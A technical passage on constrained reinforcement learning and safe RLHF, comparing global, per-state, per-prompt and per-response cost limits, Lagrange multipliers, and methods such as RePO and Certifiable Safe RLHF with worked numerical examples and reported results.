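To fix this, Misra and colleagues give each state its own multiplier and its own limit, which is 0.125 in every state. They treat the problem as a game in which one player picks actions and the other picks multipliers to penalise any excess over the limit, and they solve it by updating one state at a time. In y, both actions are within the limit, so the multiplier is zero and the agent chooses b. They conclude that b is optimal from both states and that Bellman's principle holds again.

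But by their own figures, the risk of b from the starting state is 0.15, above the limit of 0.125 they set for that state. The calculation misses this because, at the start, it compares the limit with only the risk from group 1, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and leaves out the 0.05 that b adds later. If the limit in x covers everything afterwards, as their definition of the problem requires, a is still the only allowed action. No method of computing multipliers can change this, because an agent that chooses b in y cannot keep the expected share from x within 0.125.

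There is also a practical argument against applying the original limit again in each state. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) describes a traveller who wants to minimize the expected travel time from A to C while keeping its variance below 360 squared minutes. The traveller can go through B or B′, and learns at either place whether traffic is busy. The best plan is to go to B′, then continue through B if traffic is normal or drive straight to C if it is busy.

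In busy traffic, however, the direct road from B′ has a variance of 1,024. A traveller who applies the limit again at B′ rejects that road and goes through B in busy traffic too. The traveller then always follows A–B′–B–C, which takes five minutes longer than A–B–C in all conditions. This limit is on variance, not on expected cost, but the example shows how choices that each look optimal can produce a trip that is certain to be worse than another.

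### How much does a change in starting states matter?

A designer who can't solve the problem again for every new mix of starting states may still want to know how much reward the existing policy gives up. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive a bound from the dual of the linear programme. The dual minimises Σ μ(s) v(s) + λd, and the starting distribution μ appears only in this sum, not in the conditions that v and λ must satisfy. Values of v and λ that are optimal for μ are therefore still allowed, though perhaps no longer optimal, for a new distribution ν. Since the dual is a minimisation, they give an upper bound:

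best reward under ν ≤ Σ ν(s) v(s) + λd.

In the two-state example with γ = 0, solving the problem when 75% of runs start in Left gives λ = 1, v(Left) = 0 and v(Right) = 2. If a different share q of runs starts in Left, these values give a bound of 2(1 − q), which equals the best reward when q is at least 0.5. At q = 0.6, the best reward is 0.8, but the old policy earns only 0.6. Below q = 0.5, the bound is too high because the limit no longer restricts the agent and the correct λ is zero.

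Tercan and Ozay tested the bound on 100 randomly generated problems with 100 states and two limits each. Even for the starting distributions furthest from the original one, the bound exceeded the true optimum by a median of 0.3%. Two other bounds were off by 9% and 61% in the same comparison.

The bound limits what a better policy could earn, but whether the old policy still meets its limits has to be checked separately. In Tercan and Ozay's main example, meeting the limits was the bigger problem. A motor must balance a pendulum upright at the surface of a body of water, with one limit on the time the pendulum spends under water and another on the energy the motor uses. Tercan and Ozay computed three policies, one for starts near the top, one for starts near the bottom and one for starts spread evenly over all states. They then drew 100 random starting distributions and counted how often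 each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best possible reward.

| Policy optimised for | Share found with the bound | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Starts near the top | 26% | 33% |
| Starts near the bottom | 1% | 1% |
| Evenly spread starts | 51% | 51% |

The bound took 0.03 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes for solving the problem again for every distribution.

The policy for starts near the top usually failed by using too much energy. A pendulum that starts upright needs little force to stay there, so the policy can use a lot of energy in the states it rarely visits and still meet the average limit. When more runs start in those states, the average exceeds the limit. The policy for starts near the bottom met the limits in more cases but was often too cautious to come within 0.01 of the best reward.

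Tercan and Ozay put the top-start policy's largest loss of reward at between 0.24 and 0.29 for a set of starting distributions on which it had failed this test. That loss is small, given that a single step can lower the reward by up to 16.27. The excess energy use is the more serious failure for a safety designer.

### Limits on every long run

Haviv's own answer was to use a sample-path constraint, which requires each run's long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one, rather than only the average over runs. Haviv's optimal policy does not meet this constraint. Half of its runs spend 20% of their time in bad states and the other half spend 5%, so half of the runs exceed the 12.5% average.

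Ross and Varadarajan (1989) found in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* that the two kinds of limit coincide for some decision processes but not for others. A stationary policy chooses actions by the current state alone. If every stationary policy eventually brings all its runs into the same group of states, all runs under a given policy have the same long-run average cost. That average equals the expected cost, so limiting either one has the same effect.

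A limit on expected harm and a limit on the harm in every run can differ even when the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose a robot can work in either of two connected rooms, one with a long-run harm of 0.2 and the other with 0.05, and the limit is 0.125. The robot can meet the expected limit by tossing a coin once and staying in the chosen room forever, but half of its runs then have a harm of 0.2. To meet the limit on every run, it has to divide its time between the rooms. A stationary policy can do this by changing rooms with a small probability at each step, and it loses less time in the doorway if it changes rooms less often.

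For processes like this one, in which every state can be reached from every other, Ross and Varadarajan proved that stationary policies can come as close as desired to the best reward, provided that some policy meets the limit on every run. This is not guaranteed in general for expected limits. In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), Ross and Varadarajan extended the result to processes like Haviv's, where a run can get trapped in one of several groups of states. The proof separates the groups where a run can stay forever from the states it only passes through.

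Run-by-run limits avoid Haviv's problem because each run must meet the limit on its own. A long-run average does not depend on the finite number of steps before the agent reaches y, so a policy meets the limit from x only if it also meets the same limit from every state it may reach. Osogami and Morimura identify this as the property that matters, at least for problems with a fixed end date. They prove that if any policy that satisfies the constraint now also satisfies it in every later state, and the objective is expected reward, then an optimal policy stays optimal in later states. A cap on the worst possible outcome has this property, but a cap on an average usually does not.

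Haviv acknowledged that the stricter limit can be impossible to satisfy. No policy satisfies it in the original example, because half of all runs enter group 1 whatever the agent does, and those runs spend a 0.2 share of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions affect, with separate limits of 0.125 in groups 2 and 3 and none in group 1. Action b is then optimal from both x and y. The expected share of time in bad states from x is still 0.15, but the designer no longer limits it.

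## What happens to the multiplier when each prompt or state has its own limit?

If a chatbot's expected cost must stay within d on every prompt separately, harmless answers to one prompt can't offset harmful answers to another, and each prompt x gets its own Lagrange multiplier, λ(x). If the chatbot would stay within the limit anyway, λ(x) is zero. If the limit restricts its responses, λ(x) is positive, and if every response has a cost above d, λ(x) grows without bound. A sequential task with a limit for each state works in much the same way, except that the limit also enters the agent's reward.

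### One problem per prompt

Let p(x) be the share of prompts that are x, and KL(x) the divergence between the policy and the reference policy on that prompt. The aim is to maximise the average of reward minus β KL(x), subject to

Σ π(y | x) c(x, y) ≤ d for every prompt x,

where the sum runs over responses y. Giving each limit the multiplier p(x)λ(x) produces the Lagrangian

Σ p(x) { Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − λ(x)(c(x, y) − d)] − β KL(x) }.

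The factor p(x) is a convention that makes λ(x) the weight on cost each time the prompt occurs.

If the policy can be any rule at all, its answers to one prompt place no restriction on its answers to another. Each pair of curly brackets is then a separate problem. (A real language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so its answers are linked.) Each of these problems has the same form as the one with a global limit, so the formula for π_λ in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* carries over, with λ(x) in place of λ. The right λ(x) minimises β log Z(x, λ) + λd, which is the earlier g(λ) for a single prompt. As before, expected cost falls as λ rises, here towards the cost of the cheapest response the reference policy ever gives. That leaves three cases:

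| Situation on prompt x | λ(x) |
|---|---|
| Expected cost is already within d when λ = 0 | Zero |
| Expected cost exceeds d when λ = 0, but some response costs less than d | Positive and finite, and expected cost equals d |
| Expected cost exceeds d when λ = 0, and no response costs less than d | Grows without bound |

### Two prompts, worked through

In this example, prompts A and B are equally likely, and each can get a full answer or a cautious one. A full answer has a cost of 1 on either prompt, with a reward of 1 on A and 3 on B. A cautious answer has a cost and reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, β is 1 and d is 0.5.

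If the full answer has reward R and the weight on cost is λ, the policy gives the full answer with probability

exp(R − λ) / (1 + exp(R − λ)).

This is also the expected cost, because only the full answer has a nonzero cost. The objective in the table is the average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Rule | Weights on A and B | Expected costs on A and B | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 and 0 | 0.73 and 0.95 | 1.49 |
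| Global limit | 2 and 2 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 1.12 |
| A limit for each prompt | 1 and 3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One weight that keeps both prompts within the limit | 3 and 3 | 0.12 and 0.50 | 0.65 |

Under the global limit, the two costs must average 0.5. At λ = 2, R − λ is −1 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B, which gives costs of 0.27 and 0.73. The KL penalty is 0.11 on each prompt, so the objective is 0.27 − 0.11 = 0.16 on A and 3 × 0.73 − 0.11 = 2.08 on B, or 1.12 on average. Prompt B's cost is well over 0.5, but prompt A's is low enough to keep the average at 0.5. Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation.

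With a limit for each prompt, the policy must give the full answer half the time on both prompts. This requires R − λ = 0 on each, so the multiplier is 1 on A and 3 on B. This policy happens to match the reference policy, so the KL penalty is zero. The objective is 0.5 on A and 1.5 on B, an average of 1.00.

No single weight can produce this policy. The weight must be at least 3 to bring the cost on B down to 0.5, and 3 is the best of the weights that do this. But a weight of 3 also lowers the cost on A to 0.12, far below the limit. The objective on A falls to −0.21, worse than the 0.5 that the reference policy achieves with no training.

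Even with separate limits, the policy gives a costly answer half the time, because the limit on expected cost is 0.5. A designer who wants costly answers to be rarer must lower the limit, d. In this example the multiplier is R + log((1 − d)/d) when that is positive. At d = 0.01 it is 5.6 on prompt A and 7.6 on prompt B, and each further tenfold cut in d adds about 2.3 to both.

We can add a third equally likely prompt, C, on which the full answer has a reward of −1. With no weight on cost, the policy gives the full answer to C only 27% of the time. This keeps C's expected cost below its limit, so C's multiplier is zero. The multipliers for A and B are still 1 and 3.

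Under a global limit, adding C lowers λ from 2 to 1 and raises the expected cost on prompt B from 0.73 to 0.88, because C uses little of the allowance and leaves more for the other two prompts. Policies under an average limit were hard to reuse because they depend on the mix of situations in this way. With separate limits and an unrestricted policy, the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on which other prompts users send.

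### Separate limits never raise the optimum

Replacing the global limit with two separate ones lowered the best objective from 1.12 to 1.00. With the same d, this change can never raise the best objective, because every policy that meets the separate limits also meets the global one.

The multipliers give a second proof. For any function λ(x) with no negative values, define

G = Σ p(x) [β log Z(x, λ(x)) + λ(x)d].

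If strong duality holds, the lowest value of G over all such functions is the best objective under separate limits. If λ(x) must be the same number for every prompt, G becomes the function g(λ) from the global problem, and its lowest value is the best objective under the global limit. Constant functions are among those allowed under separate limits, so the best objective there can't be higher than under the global limit. The two are equal if some constant λ(x) minimizes G, as would be the case if the full answers to A and B both had a reward of 2.

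There is also a lower bound, because a policy trained with one weight large enough to keep every prompt within the limit satisfies the separate limits, so it can't do better than the best policy that satisfies them. This gives the order in the table: 1.12, 1.00, 0.65.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, compared a fixed weight, a single multiplier learned for an average limit, and a separate multiplier for each training example. They also describe an average limit as the case where every example has the same multiplier. One of their three tasks was to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests. The probability of a refusal had to be above one threshold on each unsafe prompt and below another on each safe prompt. These are per-context limits like those in the example, with a cost of 1 for the wrong kind of response and 0 for the right one.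 Within these limits, the model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model.

| Method | Constraint loss in the worst 5% of cases | Average divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Average limit | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Separate limits | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Lower is better in both columns. In another test, the model with separate limits refused every unsafe prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit or with other methods lowered the win rate by 9%.

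In this comparison, separate limits did better on the objective as well as on the worst cases. The ordering rules that out if the limit is the same and optimisation is perfect. The average limits may have been stricter than necessary, training may have stopped short of the optimum, or the test prompts may have differed from the training prompts. Hounie and colleagues explain the result by saying that a constant multiplier penalises some inputs too heavily. The last row of the two-prompt table shows how this can happen. An average limit of 0.31 would produce a weight of 3, which gives a lower objective than separate limits of 0.5. So an average limit can give a lower objective than separate limits if the designer tightens it to control the worst prompts.

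In practice, even tightening the average limit may not prevent large violations. When Hounie and colleagues trained a model to rank search results, stricter average limits reduced the average loss but left the largest violations about as bad as before. Larger fixed weights didn't reduce the largest violations much either. With separate limits, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases was 2.4, compared with 120 with an average limit.

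*Every Sample Counts* also reports a better average objective with separate limits in all three tasks, but its figures show this in only two. In the third, where a model had to decide when to call a software tool, the average loss was 7.5 with separate limits and 7 with an average limit, a difference within the error bars.

### One row for every state

In a sequential task, an action also affects which states come next. Suppose the expected immediate cost must stay within w in each state the agent visits:

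Σ π(a | s) c(s, a) ≤ w.

This limit averages over the agent's random choice of action in s, but not over states. A hard per-step limit would instead apply to each action the agent takes.

To put the limit into the linear programme, we multiply both sides by the expected number of visits to s. This gives

Σ ρ(s, a) [c(s, a) − w] ≤ 0 for every state s,

where the sum runs over actions. The programme now has one cost row per state instead of one in total. If row s has the multiplier λ(s), the Lagrangian becomes

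Σ μ(s) v(s) + Σ ρ(s, a) [r(s, a) − λ(s)(c(s, a) − w) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)].

For fixed multipliers, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r(s, a) − λ(s)(c(s, a) − w). If the designer measures cost relative to the limit, so that w is zero, the reward is r(s, a) − λ(s)c(s, a).

Otherwise, the term λ(s)w has to stay. With a single λ, it would add the same total, λw/(1 − γ), to every policy, so leaving it out wouldn't change which policy is best. When the multiplier varies by state, the term adds more in some states than in others, and the agent partly controls which states it visits. The chatbot didn't have this problem because it can't choose its prompts.

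In the earlier example, a vehicle does three times as much harm in fog as on a clear road at the same speed. If harm is limited to 5 on each kind of road, the vehicle drives at its preferred speed of 5 on the clear road, and the multiplier there is zero. In fog it must slow to 1.67, and the multiplier is 2.22. If half of the driving is in fog, the average reward is 19.4, compared with 20 when only average harm was limited to 5.

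Suppose the vehicle can also avoid the fog by taking a clear detour, for a total reward of 10 after subtracting the lost time. Driving through the fog at 1.67 earns 13.9 and stays within the limit, so it is the better choice. The full score is also 13.9, because c = w and the penalty is zero. Without the λ(s)w term, the score in fog falls to 13.9 − 2.22 × 5 = 2.8, so the agent takes the detour even though it can drive through the fog within the limit.

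Zhao and colleagues describe a score for immediate-cost limits that also subtracts w from the cost, though its multiplier doesn't vary by state. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) derives several kinds of limit in one framework. A limit on total cost adds one constant weight to the reward, while a limit on the probability of an action in each state adds a term for the limit and weights that vary by state.

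For example, suppose a vehicle may brake hard at most 10% of the time in each state. In the framework of De Cooman and Suykens, the reward for braking hard falls by 0.9λ(s), and the reward for every other action rises by 0.1λ(s). An agent's average reward in a state is unchanged if it brakes hard exactly 10% of the time there, and falls if it brakes hard more often.

De Cooman and Suykens also prove that limits with slack leave the reward unchanged. For one type of limit, their result excludes actions that the policy never takes in a given state. The rows above have a similar exception. If the agent never visits s, row s becomes 0 ≤ 0, and complementary slackness no longer forces λ(s) to be zero. A positive multiplier is therefore not proof that the agent ever comes close to a limit.

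An earlier paper, *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021), limits how often the agent visits each state. In one example, electric vehicles in Manhattan must recharge without overcrowding any charging station. Each state with a cap on visits gets a multiplier σ(s), which the algorithm subtracts from the reward there and adjusts by dual ascent. The penalty at an overcrowded station therefore rises until enough vehicles go elsewhere.

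In this case the limit term can be dropped, because the cap is a fixed number that does not grow with the number of visits. Qin and colleagues point out that imposing the same caps through ordinary limits on total cost would require a separate cost function for every state. If states vary continuously, that means infinitely many cost functions.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, limit the expected total cost from each starting state, so the multiplier depends on where the run began. A run that starts in s₀ has the score r − λ(s₀)c at every later step, so two runs with different starting states can pass through the same intersection with different weights on harm. A policy that sees only the current state can't always do what is best for both. To do that, it would need to know where the run began, or at least which multiplier applies.

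These multipliers are easy to store when there are only a few states. For a vehicle with continuous speed and distance, researchers usually train a neural network to output them.

### When the multiplier never settles

If even the cautious answer to a prompt has a cost of 0.6 and the limit d is still 0.5, dual ascent adds at least 0.1α to that prompt's multiplier in every round, where α is the step size, so the multiplier grows without bound. The policy moves closer and closer to always giving the cautious answer, which is the safest it can be on that prompt. Other prompts are unaffected if the policy is unrestricted, but in a shared network one very large multiplier could dominate training.

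De Cooman and Suykens find the same divergence for each type of limit they study. Peng and colleagues use this divergence in their proof. If a policy breaks its limit, increasing λ lowers its score without bound, so any policy with a finite worst-case score must stay within its limit.

A multiplier can also diverge when the limit is achievable. If d is zero in the two-prompt example, a policy that always gives the cautious answer meets the limit. But the probability of the riskier answer, exp(R − λ)/(1 + exp(R − λ)), is above zero for every finite λ, so the policy only approaches the limit as λ grows. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* notes that the best λ need not be finite and therefore searches within a bounded interval. The same problem can arise when a limit applies to every response.

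We can distinguish the two situations by how the dual function behaves as the multiplier grows. At d = 0, it levels off at log ½, or about −0.69, on each prompt. This is the objective value of always giving the cautious answer, which has no reward and a KL penalty of 0.69. If d is below the lowest cost of any response, the dual function decreases without bound.

One remedy is to cap the multiplier. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Everywhere Learning* that capping every multiplier at Γ is the dual equivalent of letting each limit be exceeded with a penalty of Γ per unit. In the two-prompt example, a cap of 2 has no effect on prompt A, whose multiplier is 1. It lowers prompt B's multiplier from 3 to 2, which raises the expected cost there from 0.50 to 0.73. The cap loosens only the limits that are hardest to enforce. This makes training more stable, but the loosened limits may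 be the ones on dangerous prompts.

Hounie and colleagues instead add a penalty of κu² for exceeding a limit by u. The multiplier at the optimum is then 2κu, which is finite whenever u is. In the safety task, their model with strict limits gave harmless responses to 96% of test prompts. With looser settings of κ, it stayed closer to the reference model, but the share of harmless responses fell to 77% and then 60%.

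### λ(x) as a price

In the two-prompt example with separate limits, loosening the limit on prompt A from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the average objective by about 0.005, and doing the same for prompt B raises it by about 0.015. The gain per unit of expected cost is half the multiplier because each prompt occurs half the time.

In general, loosening the limit on x by a small amount raises the average objective by about p(x)λ(x) times that amount. Boero and colleagues prove a version of this for much more general problems. They interpret λ(x) as the sensitivity of the optimum to the limit at x, relative to how often x occurs. The multipliers also act like a change in the mix of training data. If the multiplier is 1 for prompt A and 3 for prompt B, cost on B counts as much as it would if B were three times as common as A.

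A prompt's own multiplier doesn't depend on how common the prompt is. If B made up only one prompt in 100 and A the rest, B's multiplier would still be 3, although loosening B's limit by 0.01 would add only 0.0003 to the average reward. Under a global limit, λ would fall to about 1.02, and expected cost on B would rise to 0.88. A global limit can thus allow a high expected cost on a rare prompt where higher cost earns much more reward, because that prompt barely affects the average cost.

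The difference between the two multipliers shows how much reward is lost by using separate limits. Moving 0.01 of the allowance from A to B would leave average cost unchanged and raise the average objective by about 0.01. Only the global limit allows such transfers, and at its solution both prompts have a multiplier of 2, so no further transfer would raise the average objective.

For neural networks, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Learning Samples Importance* that the multipliers still bound how much the best objective can improve when limits loosen, but only up to the duality gap.

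Prompt B has the higher multiplier, 3, because its full answer is more rewarding, so it takes a larger penalty to hold the policy back. This does not mean that anyone considers harm on B three times as bad, since the full answer has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.5 on both prompts. If the reference policy gave the full answer to B only 10% of the time, the multiplier would fall from 3 to 0.80, with no change in anyone's view of the harm. Measuring cost in units half as large would also halve the multiplier.

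Varying multipliers also don't require a new kind of agent. Once they are fixed, r(x, y) − λ(x)c(x, y) gives one number for each prompt and response, so it is an ordinary reward function. But the weight on cost now depends on the prompt. If λ is 1 on prompt A and 3 on prompt B, a response with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 scores 1 on A and −1 on B. These scores are only meaningful for comparing responses to the same prompt, because adding 10 to the score of every response to B would leave the best policy unchanged.

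A designer who thinks harm on B is three times as bad could set the weights to 1 and 3 by hand. At first the policy would be the same as with separate limits. But if the reward for a full answer to B rose from 3 to 4, the weight on B would stay at 3 and expected cost on B would rise to 0.73. With separate limits, the multiplier for B would rise to 4 and expected cost on B would stay at 0.50.

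## Can one multiplier enforce a limit on every single response?

If a chatbot answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, the average cost is −2.5. That meets a limit of 0, even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate safety compensation, in which safe answers offset unsafe ones. Limiting the expected cost on each prompt separately doesn't fully prevent it, because different responses to the same prompt can still offset one another.

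Peng and colleagues also observed the effect when they fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on prompts where its average cost was already below the limit but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF, which limits only the average, did not improve safety further. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under a method that penalised every unsafe response.

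### Penalising only the excess

That method is Rectified Policy Optimization, or RePO. It replaces the cost of a response with its rectified cost, max(c(x, y) − d, 0), which is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The two answers above have rectified costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Since rectified costs are never negative, they average zero only if the policy has no chance of giving a response over the limit. A limit on every response therefore becomes a single condition,

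average of max(c(x, y) − d, 0) = 0,

and a single condition needs only one multiplier. For a given λ, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ max(c(x, y) − d, 0)

minus the usual KL penalty.

With rectified cost, one multiplier can work for every prompt because setting it too high does little harm. In the earlier two-prompt example, a multiplier on ordinary cost that was high enough for prompt B was too high for prompt A. A multiplier on rectified cost, however high, penalises only responses that the limit already forbids.

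### Why no finite multiplier may be enough

No policy can have an expected excess below zero, so Slater's condition fails and nothing guarantees a finite multiplier.

In the two-prompt example, let the limit of 0.5 now apply to each response instead of the expected cost. The full answer has a cost of 1, so the limit forbids it on both prompts. Its rectified cost is 0.5, and for a given λ the policy gives it with probability

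exp(R − 0.5λ) / (1 + exp(R − 0.5λ)),

where the reward R is 1 on prompt A and 3 on prompt B.

| λ | Probability of the full answer on A | Probability of the full answer on B | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | −0.687 |
| Limit as λ grows | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |

As with a limit of zero on expected cost, the policy keeps some chance of giving the full answer at every finite λ, and the objective only approaches −0.69. Strong duality holds only as λ goes to infinity. The stricter rule also greatly reduces the reward, since the best objective was 1.00 when the limit applied to each prompt's expected cost.

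The KL penalty makes the multiplier infinite. If the full answer has probability p, the objective increases with p at a rate of R + log((1 − p)/p). This rate grows without bound as p approaches zero, and so does the multiplier. Without the KL penalty, the full answer would score R − 0.5λ and the cautious one 0, so any λ above 6 would rule out the full answer on both prompts.

Peng and colleagues therefore call λ a penalty that never decreases, rather than a Lagrange multiplier. Each round adds the average rectified cost, times a step size, to λ, and that average can't be negative. To keep λ manageable, they capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B.

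The update also depends on which responses the model happens to give. If 1% of responses are unsafe, about 28% of batches of 128 contain no unsafe response, and λ doesn't change in those rounds.

### What happens in a training step

RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses contribute r to the objective, while unsafe ones contribute

(r − λc) / (1 + λ).

Training uses only one multiplier, λ, but the weight on cost is zero for a safe response and λ/(1 + λ) for an unsafe one. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore have different weights, which would not be possible with a multiplier λ(x) that depends only on the prompt.

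Suppose λ is 3, and a prompt has two safe responses, one with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1 and the other with a reward of 1 and a cost of −5. Safe RLHF applies (r − λc)/(1 + λ) to both, which gives 1.25 and 4, so it ranks the less helpful one higher. RePO doesn't raise a safe response's score for being more harmless, so it scores them 2 and 1 and ranks the more helpful one higher.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from the two groups on a similar scale, but it also caps the weight on an unsafe response's cost at 1, however large λ becomes. In the theory, by contrast, the penalty on excess cost grows until it outweighs any reward. Raising λ from 15 to 80 only increases the weight from 0.94 to 0.99. Peng and colleagues also multiply the reward term by 0.1 for Alpaca-7B, so a unit of cost in an unsafe response never counts for more than about ten units of reward in a safe one.

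The update also compares each response's cost with the cost predicted by a second network, the critic, instead of using the raw cost. If the critic predicted a cost of 5 and the response has a cost of 2, the cost term makes that response more likely, even though it is still unsafe. This can move the model towards safety in stages, but it doesn't discourage every unsafe response.

### RePO on two language models

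Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses DPO to train first for helpfulness and then for safety. For the results in the table, they used a learned cost model to judge responses to test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset. They also used GPT-4o to judge responses to a separate collection of about 500 prompts, 100 of them from the same dataset.

| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
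|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

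The results for Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B show safety compensation. The average cost is almost 7 below the limit, yet 23% of responses are unsafe. RePO produced the largest share of safe responses for both models according to both judges, and it was the only method that didn't reduce either model's average reward. But some of its responses were still unsafe, even according to the cost model used to train it.

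GPT-4o's lower figures are probably due more to the prompts than to the judge. GPT-4o rated 94% of the responses from the RePO version of Alpaca-7B as safe on the 100 prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, close to the cost model's 96%, but only 49% on prompts that ask for physically dangerous advice. On controversial topics, SACPO did better than RePO with Alpaca-7B, 80.5% to 67.5%.

RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of rectification alone. For Alpaca-7B, they used Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other researchers had trained and released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained all the models themselves but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. The training experiments at the start of this section are better evidence that an average limit leaves unsafe responses uncorrected.

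### A fixed penalty on the average

A related method also penalises only the excess, but takes the average first:

maximise R(π) − κ max(C(π) − d, 0).

For the costs of −10 and 5, this penalty is zero because the average is below the limit. RePO's penalty rectifies each cost before averaging, so it is positive. Rectifying the average still allows safety compensation, but makes the weight κ easier to choose.

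In the two-prompt example with a global limit of 0.5, the multiplier is 2. With κ = 3, the best policy is exactly the one the global limit requires, because the penalty for going over the limit exceeds the reward gained, and going further below it brings no benefit. An ordinary weight of 3 would lower average cost to 0.31. With κ = 1, the reward gained by exceeding the limit outweighs the penalty, and average cost rises to 0.69. A penalty that gives exactly the constrained solution at a finite weight is called an exact penalty.

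*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. But κ may have to be strictly larger. In the example of a vehicle with two speeds, the multiplier is 4 and the limit on average harm is 3. With κ = 4, every mixture with an average harm between 3 and 5 scores 17, so mixtures that exceed the limit score as well as the one that just meets it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply an exact penalty to each policy update and tighten the penalty's threshold as the policy nears the limit, so that the policy doesn't reach the limit too early.

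*CSPO* (2026) points out that only certain penalties with a kink at the limit are exact at a finite weight. A quadratic penalty is nearly flat just above the limit, so whenever the limit restricts the policy, a slight violation improves the penalized objective. A large weight can also make training noisier and the policy too cautious. If no finite multiplier exists, as with a limit on every response in the two-prompt example, no finite κ makes the penalty exact.

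### What Certifiable Safe RLHF guarantees

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies this kind of penalty, with a fixed weight λ, to language models. Its theorem compares a policy π̂ that maximises the penalised objective with a policy π* that is optimal under the limit. By this theorem, if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, then π̂ earns at least as much reward as π* and exceeds the limit on average cost by at most ε.

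The proof needs only a few steps. Let u be the amount by which π̂ exceeds the limit. Since π* has no excess and π̂ has the best penalised score,

R(π̂) − λu ≥ R(π*), so u ≤ [R(π̂) − R(π*)]/λ.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the right-hand side is at most R_max/λ, which gives the result. But if rewards can be as low as −R_max, the difference in reward can be twice as large, so λ must be at least 2R_max/ε. Suppose the only safe policy has a reward of −1, while another has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's λ is 10. The second policy then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the safe policy's −1, even though it exceeds the limit by more than ε.

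The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, and it omits the KL penalty used in the experiments. In those experiments, CS-RLHF chose λ by trial, without using R_max. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a trained model.

Even perfect training would guarantee a limit only on average cost, and the paper states that the objective does not enforce safety on each sample. If each cost were rectified before averaging, as in RePO, the same proof would bound the expected excess of a single response by R_max/λ for nonnegative rewards. Large violations would then be rare but still possible.

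If best-of-N sampling uses the score r − λ max(c − d, 0), each chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that at least one candidate is within the limit and that λ and the rewards meet the conditions above. In a test with ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen CS-RLHF responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

### Learned cost and actual harm

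All of these guarantees concern the score of a learned cost model. A response that people consider harmful can have a score within the limit, and then no multiplier will discourage it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that its cost model rated 898 of 1,000 responses from its trained model as safe, but human experts judged 56 of those 898 to be unsafe.

The cost model of Safe RLHF can also make the opposite error, because rankings can push the score of a safe response above zero. If people consistently rank one safe response as slightly more harmful than another, the model has to separate their scores. With k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 rankings but only k safety labels, so the rankings outweigh the labels more as k grows. In the paper's simplified calculation, this takes only about five responses.

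With an average limit, such an error adds a little to the total. In RePO, it also moves a safe response into the unsafe group, where the update penalises the response's cost and gives its reward less weight.

It is unclear how common these errors are. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that, in a test on 1,000 labelled examples, the cost model of Safe RLHF flagged 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe and had an overall accuracy of 58%. Peng and colleagues trained a smaller cost model on data from the same project and measured an accuracy of 86% on safety labels. The two tests may have used different data or thresholds, but the gap is too large to take either figure as typical.

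CS-RLHF trained its own cost model on safe and unsafe labels rather than rankings. An ablation that changed the cost model and the training objective separately shows how much each contributed. The figures are the shares of responses that human evaluators judged safe.

| Cost model | Safe RLHF's multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 64.0% | 70.3% |
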